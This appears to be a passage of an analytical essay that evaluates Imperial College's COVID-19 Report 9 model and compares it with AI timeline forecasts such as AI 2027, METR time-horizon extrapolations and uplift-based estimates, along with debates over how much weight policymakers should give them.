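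Even with all this variation, neither scenario matched the deaths that the UK later recorded, because the simulated epidemics started too slowly. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), the Edinburgh team of Rice, Wynne and colleagues reran CovidSim with the data available in March. They found that the program would have forecast the later epidemic well if its users had set R0 to about 3.5. Ackland wrote in The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) that the Imperial model had "proved remarkably accurate". That is a fair verdict on the program, but the R0 it needed was well above the range of 2.0 to 2.6 that Report 9 explored.

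### The result on school closures

The BMJ paper got more attention for a different finding, that adding school and university closures to case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of the over-70s increased total deaths in the model. The team at first thought this result was a mistake, but they replicated it.

Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist, explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9* how closing schools can lead to more deaths. With schools shut, children and the wider community build up no immunity, so more vulnerable people die if all the measures then end together. The same rebound follows any short-lived suppression.

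The result depends on what happens after the measures end. Matt Keeling of Warwick stressed that in every simulation the measures lasted from 18 April to 18 July and then ended entirely, so a second wave ran without controls. Woolhouse thought this "probably unrealistic", because the government was already reimposing measures when the paper appeared. Ackland accepted that the result holds only if no vaccination programme succeeds for a couple of years, and the first vaccinations in the UK came two months after he wrote that.

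The finding may not be due only to those assumptions, though. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, which fitted a different model to the epidemics of 74 countries from 2020 to 2022, found that school closures reduced the burden of disease in most countries. The UK was at the unfavourable extreme, with a median estimate that closures raised deaths by 7%. That rise is small enough that the true effect could easily have been a reduction, and it gives little support to the view that Report 9 contained an ignored warning of disaster.

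### Which inputs were wrong, and in which direction

Ferguson stands by the report's main conclusions but has described its weaknesses in some detail. The table lists the main ones and the direction in which each pushed the results.

| Input | Report 9 | Later evidence or judgement | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | As easily infected as adults | Under-14s less easily infected in the first wave | Overstated the effect of closing schools |
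| R0 | 2.0–2.6 | About 2.8–3 | Made suppression look easier |
| Stage of the epidemic | Matched to 20 deaths by 14 March | Substantially further advanced | Understated deaths under suppression |
| Infections needing hospital care | 4.4% | About 3% | Overstated hospital demand |
| Stay in intensive care | 10 days | Substantially shorter | Overstated beds in use |
| Place of death | All severely ill patients go to hospital | Over 3,000 deaths in private homes, many more in care homes | Overstated hospital demand for a given number of deaths |
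| Distancing of over-70s | Most outside contacts fall 75% | Optimistic | Made mitigation look better |
| Behaviour | No spontaneous change | People do change their habits | Overstated unmitigated deaths |

Some of the assumptions were close to later estimates. Report 9 assumed an infection fatality ratio of 0.9%, and several later studies estimated about 1% for Britain's first wave. It also assumed that a third of infections cause no symptoms, and a literature review in November 2020 estimated 35%.

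Ferguson is judging his own work here, but the list doesn't read as self-serving. The errors about hospitals made the epidemic look more burdensome than it was, but those about growth and timing made it look easier to control. Part of the growth error was bad luck, because the strain that dominated Europe's first wave carried a mutation absent from the original Wuhan virus. The Edinburgh R0 estimate of 3.5 suggests that, if anything, he still understates this error.

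Correcting the known hospital errors would not bring Report 9's best mitigation package within intensive care capacity. The report projected that the package would need at least eight times the available beds. Hospital demand in the model is proportional to severity, so severity would have to be overstated about eightfold before demand fitted within capacity. Cutting severity to a third, equivalent to a fatality ratio of 0.3%, still leaves demand at about 2.7 times capacity. Correcting the hospital errors has a similar effect. Reducing admissions from 4.4% of infections to 3%, and supposing that intensive care stays were only half as long as assumed, cuts the need for beds to about 34% of the original figure.

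The case for suppression was more sensitive to the assumed R0. Measures that block 60% of transmission bring R down to 0.96 if R0 is 2.4, so the epidemic slowly shrinks, but only to 1.2 if R0 is 3, so it grows. Ferguson accepts that with the higher value only the strictest package in the report could be expected to work. The other two suppression packages that Report 9 offered as workable probably would not have worked.

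This test is incomplete because it varies severity but not behaviour. If frightened people had cut their contacts early enough, the peak under mitigation could have been much lower than the model projected, and adjusting the fatality ratio can't account for that.

### Was 510,000 a failed prediction?

Many critics treated the gap between 510,000 and the actual death toll as proof that the model had failed. Fund listed that figure alongside Ferguson's earlier forecasts, such as "up to 50,000" deaths from BSE ("mad cow disease"), which killed 177 people in the UK. Gelman at first largely accepted the list, then added a partial correction when a reader found the original BSE paper. The paper gave a 95% interval of 50 to 50,000 deaths, and Fund had quoted only the upper end. The 177 deaths fall within that interval, though an interval that wide is not much use to a policymaker.

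Readers of *So the real scandal is* also explained why the charge about COVID-19 is wrong. The report projected about 510,000 deaths if there were no controls and nobody changed their behaviour. That condition was never met, so the outcome cannot refute the projection. However, the report's wording, "we would predict", made it easy to mistake the projection for an unconditional forecast.

By the same logic, the model's defenders cannot subtract the actual death toll from 510,000 and call the difference lives saved by lockdown, because some of that difference would have come from people protecting themselves.

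Parts of a conditional projection can still be checked against what happened. Report 9's fatality ratio held up well, but its R0 was too low. The suppression scenarios, whose conditions came closest to being met, projected too few deaths. With all four measures and an R0 of 2.4, Report 9 projected 8,700 to 39,000 deaths over two years, but the UK had already recorded about 31,000 by early May 2020. Ferguson attributes the underestimate to the country having acted later than in any scenario the team modelled.

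Bulgaria, which Ferguson points to, offers some indirect evidence on the unmitigated figure. It had largely lifted its restrictions by the autumn of 2020 and did not significantly reimpose them. About 0.25% of its population died in the November and December wave, measured by excess deaths, and another 0.2% died the following spring. The same share of the UK's population would be about 300,000 people. The two countries differ, and the more transmissible Alpha variant caused the spring wave, but death tolls of roughly this size were clearly possible.

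Critics cite Sweden, which closed only its secondary schools, never imposed a general lockdown, and had far fewer deaths than projections attributed to "the Imperial model" implied. Those projections came from a group at Uppsala University, which Ferguson says wrote its own simulation and used neither CovidSim's code nor its parameter files. The attribution was therefore wrong, but this doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Ferguson's team also published projections for every country, including Sweden, using a simpler model. Sweden's experience is good evidence that voluntary changes and limited rules can do a lot to curb an epidemic, and so that scenarios without behavioural change overstate what would happen. It doesn't show that an epidemic with no such changes would have been mild.

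### Could the report justify a lockdown?

Philosophers debated whether evidence like this was good enough to act on. In 2020 Eric Winsberg, Jason Brennan and Chris Surprenant argued that governments owe their citizens strong evidence when they restrict basic liberties as severely as lockdowns did, and that they had not provided it in spring 2020. The Imperial model was one of their main targets. Philippe van Basshuysen and Lucie White replied in 2021 that the facts did not support the critics' claims about inadequate projections, biased estimates and the harms of lockdown. They concluded only that this case against lockdowns failed, not that lockdowns were justified. Each side then published a further response.

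The checks on CovidSim support van Basshuysen and White on the narrow point about mitigation and hospitals, where the evidence was strong enough to hold despite large errors in the inputs. The checks don't settle the wider dispute, because justifying a lockdown requires a government to compare its benefits with its harms. Report 9 did not estimate those harms, so even a perfect version of its model could have supplied only part of the justification.

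Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, criticises how the team presented its evidence, leaving aside whether that evidence was sufficient. Report 9 varied R0, severity and the policies, but it never discussed how the model might differ from Britain. The simulated country had no care homes, essential workers or crowded supermarkets, yet the team presented its results as what they would expect to happen in the real one. He argues that a general warning that these are only model outputs wouldn't help much, because policymakers cannot work out for themselves how far to trust them, just as they couldn't read a map without a key.

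Nguyen recommends two practices from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. One is to state a level of confidence in projections, and the other is to use expert judgement to adjust raw model results into claims about the actual world. One objection is that this brings personal opinion into scientific advice. Nguyen answers that there are several kinds of objectivity, and that reporting a model's output uncritically doesn't satisfy all of them.

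Ferguson believes that the written caveats and discussion gave Whitty and Vallance a good understanding of the uncertainties. He also argues that in a fast-moving crisis, best-effort modelling by several groups is far better than none. But his own experience supports Nguyen's proposal. He told several SAGE meetings that a fatality ratio of 1% was likely, but officials treated it as part of a worst case. They might have found the figure harder to set aside if the modelling papers had stated how confident he was in it.

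## The comparison with AI timeline and scenario models

Few people have explicitly compared Report 9 with AI forecasts. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who covered the report in a graduate seminar on forecasting, is one of the few AI researchers to discuss it by name. In his post *Into the Waves*, Recht (2026) wrote that it had "all the hallmarks of a bad forecast": concrete numbers with no allowance for uncertainty, code that outsiders could not see for over a month, and no estimate of any harm beyond deaths and hospital load. Some of this is overstated. For instance, he gives a single toll of 20,000 deaths under suppression, while the report's tables range from 5,600 to 120,000. He draws no parallel with AI in the post.

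Looser comparisons with the pandemic can support the opposite conclusion. *On AI Doom* describes late February 2020, when US cases were doubling every three days and the head of the World Health Organization was stressing how few cases there were outside China. The essay uses that episode to argue for taking warnings about AI seriously. Its argument is about noticing exponential growth early and doesn't depend on whether CovidSim was any good.

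### AI 2027 and its timeline model

The best-known AI counterpart to Report 9 is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario from a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI help. In mid-2026 China starts to pool its leading researchers. In 2027 AI overtakes human programmers, research accelerates further, and superintelligence follows. The scenario has two endings. In the darker one, companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone.

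The AI Futures Project team wrote of its scenario, *AI 2027*, that "much of this is guesswork". A footnote explains that the story shows "something like our mode", meaning roughly the most likely course of events, and that the team's median dates were somewhat later. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland accepted that trade-off because he thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when a particular one was unlikely.

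A timeline model supported the 2027 date. It estimated when there would be a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two versions used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times how long people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds with a given reliability, which is called the AI's time horizon. In early 2025, the longest time horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes.

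The forecasters chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need and calculated when the trend would reach it. They gave about 40% weight to exponential growth, with the horizon doubling every 4.5 months, and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months. This total approaches 45 months as n grows, so the horizon becomes infinite at 45 months.

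The table applies both curves to the thresholds that two of the forecasters chose, counting a working month as 167 hours.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The full model then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and moved the dates earlier to account for AI speeding up the research. The second adjustment applied to both curves, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially.

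In June 2025 a computational physicist who had gone through the code published a long critique. The physicist showed that on the superexponential curve, superhuman coders arrive before the end of 2029 even if today's AI has a time horizon of a nanosecond and the job requires one of a trillion years. The forecasters had entered the 10% figure with no uncertainty, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model. METR had only 11 data points, and the physicist fitted two curves to them about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. In the more complicated version, which the team preferred, a curve was fitted to benchmark scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves.

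Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic a $500 bounty, dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve, and agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model. They still concluded that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that leaving out an important factor because nobody has data on it makes a forecast worse, and asked which model the critic would use instead. By then Lifland had revised the model. Its two versions now had median dates of 2029 and 2030 for superhuman coders, but still gave a 25–40% chance of them by the end of 2027.

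They have a point, since any forecast of something unprecedented will contain guesses. But the more a simulation's result depends on guesses, the more it is evidence of the forecasters' judgement. Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths barely depended on CovidSim's detail, while the date in AI 2027 depended heavily on the detail of its model. The physicist calculated that METR's plain exponential trend reaches the two thresholds in 2031 and 2035. The gap between those dates and 2027 came mostly from the forecasters' judgement about how growth would speed up. Lifland himself accepted that so many free parameters were a reason to distrust the result.

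### How the dates have moved

Large revisions are common in this field. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy published a report known as Biological Anchors, which estimated the computing power needed to train a transformative AI by comparing it with the human brain. Her median estimate for when such an AI would arrive was about 2050. The report became a standard reference, and within two years she had revised her median to about 2040.

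In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model and changed the milestone to an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Readers of the announcement took the forecast to have moved back from 2027 to 2031. Kokotajlo replied in the comments on the project's blog post that his own shift was "more like from 2027 to 2029".

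Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast recent trend, and both now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift.

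The next update, later in 2026, made the dates slightly earlier again. The AI Futures Project conceded that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. The team now prefers a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 today and at 20 for an automated coder, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

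The answer is only as reliable as the estimate of present uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and the same calculation starting from that figure gives about 44 months. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, surveyed its staff and got an average of 4. Starting from 4, and using the 3.5-month doubling time that the team inferred from such surveys, the calculation gives nine months. The two starting figures come from people in the same industry who were asked about their own work in the same year, yet they lead to dates almost three years apart.

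The team also graded AI 2027 against events and found that progress had run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The early-2026 chapter on coding held up well, but China had not consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted it would. The scenario was too fast, though most other forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in geopolitical prediction, had underestimated it most. A policymaker who had ignored AI 2027 because its model was shaky, and relied on superforecasters instead, would have been further from the truth.

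### Arguments over how much weight to give the numbers

Probabilities of catastrophe, often called p(doom), attract the most scorn. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates including 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Harford (2026) mocked the habit of making up a number when the considerations are too tangled to hold in one's head.

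Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, have made the fullest case against using these probabilities in policy. Insurers can price car insurance because they have data on many past accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a good set of past cases nor a tested theory, so they rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, and argue that severe restrictions on AI could increase the danger.

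Aryeh Englander, a reader, replied that if nobody can forecast the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would backfire. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, had earlier attacked a similar inference, from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". British officials reasoned in much the same way in early 2020, when they treated a fatality ratio of 1% as a worst case.

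The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who fear AI catastrophe to produce an explicit model that others can examine. Defenders answer that such models exist. For timing they are right, since anyone can now change the parameters of the AI Futures Project's model on its website and see how the forecast dates change. But that model estimates when AI will reach certain capabilities, not whether people would be harmed or how many. Report 9 modeled the whole path from infections to hospital beds and deaths. In AI, the step from capability to harm still rests on argument and on the kind of personal probability that Hinton called a guess.

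### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Epidemiologists knew why an epidemic grows and what ends it, whereas AI forecasters have measured trends without a comparable account of what would end them. Recht cites work suggesting that disease forecasts appear skilful when there is an easy pattern to follow, such as a season or a stretch of exponential growth, and fail without one. Timeline models also depend on exponential growth, so a few years of accurate forecasts would be weak evidence that they can predict a change in the trend.

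Within a week of Report 9, hospital data showed that the UK epidemic was about two weeks further along than the modellers had thought. The Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy, has pointed out that people could check epidemic models against deaths. AI timeline models can be checked every few months, when METR tests a new system, and the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later as a result. Those checks concern the pace of progress, and there is no running count of smaller catastrophes for checking whether a 10% risk of a very large one is about right.

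AI timeline models also have less independent confirmation than Report 9 had. Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built different kinds of model, though they shared some inputs. The AI Futures Project was struck that its three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave similar dates for an automated coder. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at results while choosing, though they admit they may have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift figures.

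In 2026, a separate forecast also moved towards earlier dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. This is weaker corroboration than it looks, because Kokotajlo had partly deferred to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, in setting his own numbers.

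In the UK, SPI-M-O and SAGE compared the epidemic models before ministers heard the results. AI timeline models have no settled equivalent, and much of the scrutiny happens in blog posts and comment threads. That scrutiny has still been useful. The code behind AI 2027 was open to inspection, and within three months an outsider had found errors that the team acknowledged. By contrast, outsiders could not examine any version of CovidSim until the UK had been in lockdown for about a month. But nobody in the informal system has the job of telling a government which criticisms matter.

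Confusion about assumptions has affected AI timeline forecasts as well as the figure of 510,000 deaths. Report 9 stated that its figure assumed nobody changed their behaviour, but many readers missed this. Until 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI. Its documents implied that they did, while some authors assumed no such action. The forecasts now describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. If governments do slow AI down and it arrives later than forecast, the delay will not refute the forecasts or show by itself that the policy worked.

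The biggest difference is how much harm comes from waiting for better evidence. In March 2020, a week's delay more than tripled infections, whereas an AI time horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 4% in a week. Ministers in March 2020 had to act on a model that nobody outside Imperial had checked, but governments looking at AI have had time to commission rival models and compare them. That advantage could disappear if AI starts to accelerate its own development, as the timeline models predict, and the damage might then be impossible to reverse. The slower pace gives governments time to check the models, but it doesn't justify waiting until their predictions are certain.

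### What AI models have influenced so far

AI 2027 drew almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks, and its authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. It is harder to find a major decision that the scenario directly affected.

The most relevant decision was Anthropic's delay in training its next model. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. The first reason it gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer, which is an observation and not the output of a timeline model. Amodei disclosed the training delay in a second essay two months later, as reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

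Lifland (2026) used the model after the decision had been made, to estimate what the decision would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he calculated that delaying the training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research would continue. He thought the model slightly underestimated the delay. Amodei had also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and had committed Anthropic to a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland estimated that the longer wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and that the 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about four weeks.

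Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results the next day. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement shows that other people can run the model but is little evidence of whether the model is right.

This use of a model is closer to Report 9 than AI 2027 was, because it compares policies. Report 9's ranking of mitigation policies stayed the same under large changes in its inputs, and the ranking here may too. A one-off delay that leaves research running should gain less time than a wait that applies to every new model. The estimated numbers of days deserve much less trust than the ranking, since they come from the middle of very wide distributions.

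The forecasters also proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (July 2026). A finding that Anthropic's measures achieve little supports the case for stronger ones, so readers may suspect that the forecasters' policy views influenced it. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and Imperial's team faced the same suspicion after it called suppression the only viable strategy. In both cases, the remedy is to have a second group check the result with a different model.

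The UK government's AI Scenarios 2030 sets out five possible futures instead of one. Officials can use them to ask whether a policy would still make sense if progress stalled or sped up, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But they need a quantitative model to estimate whether a six-week delay gains days or months, and the published estimates currently all come from the same model.
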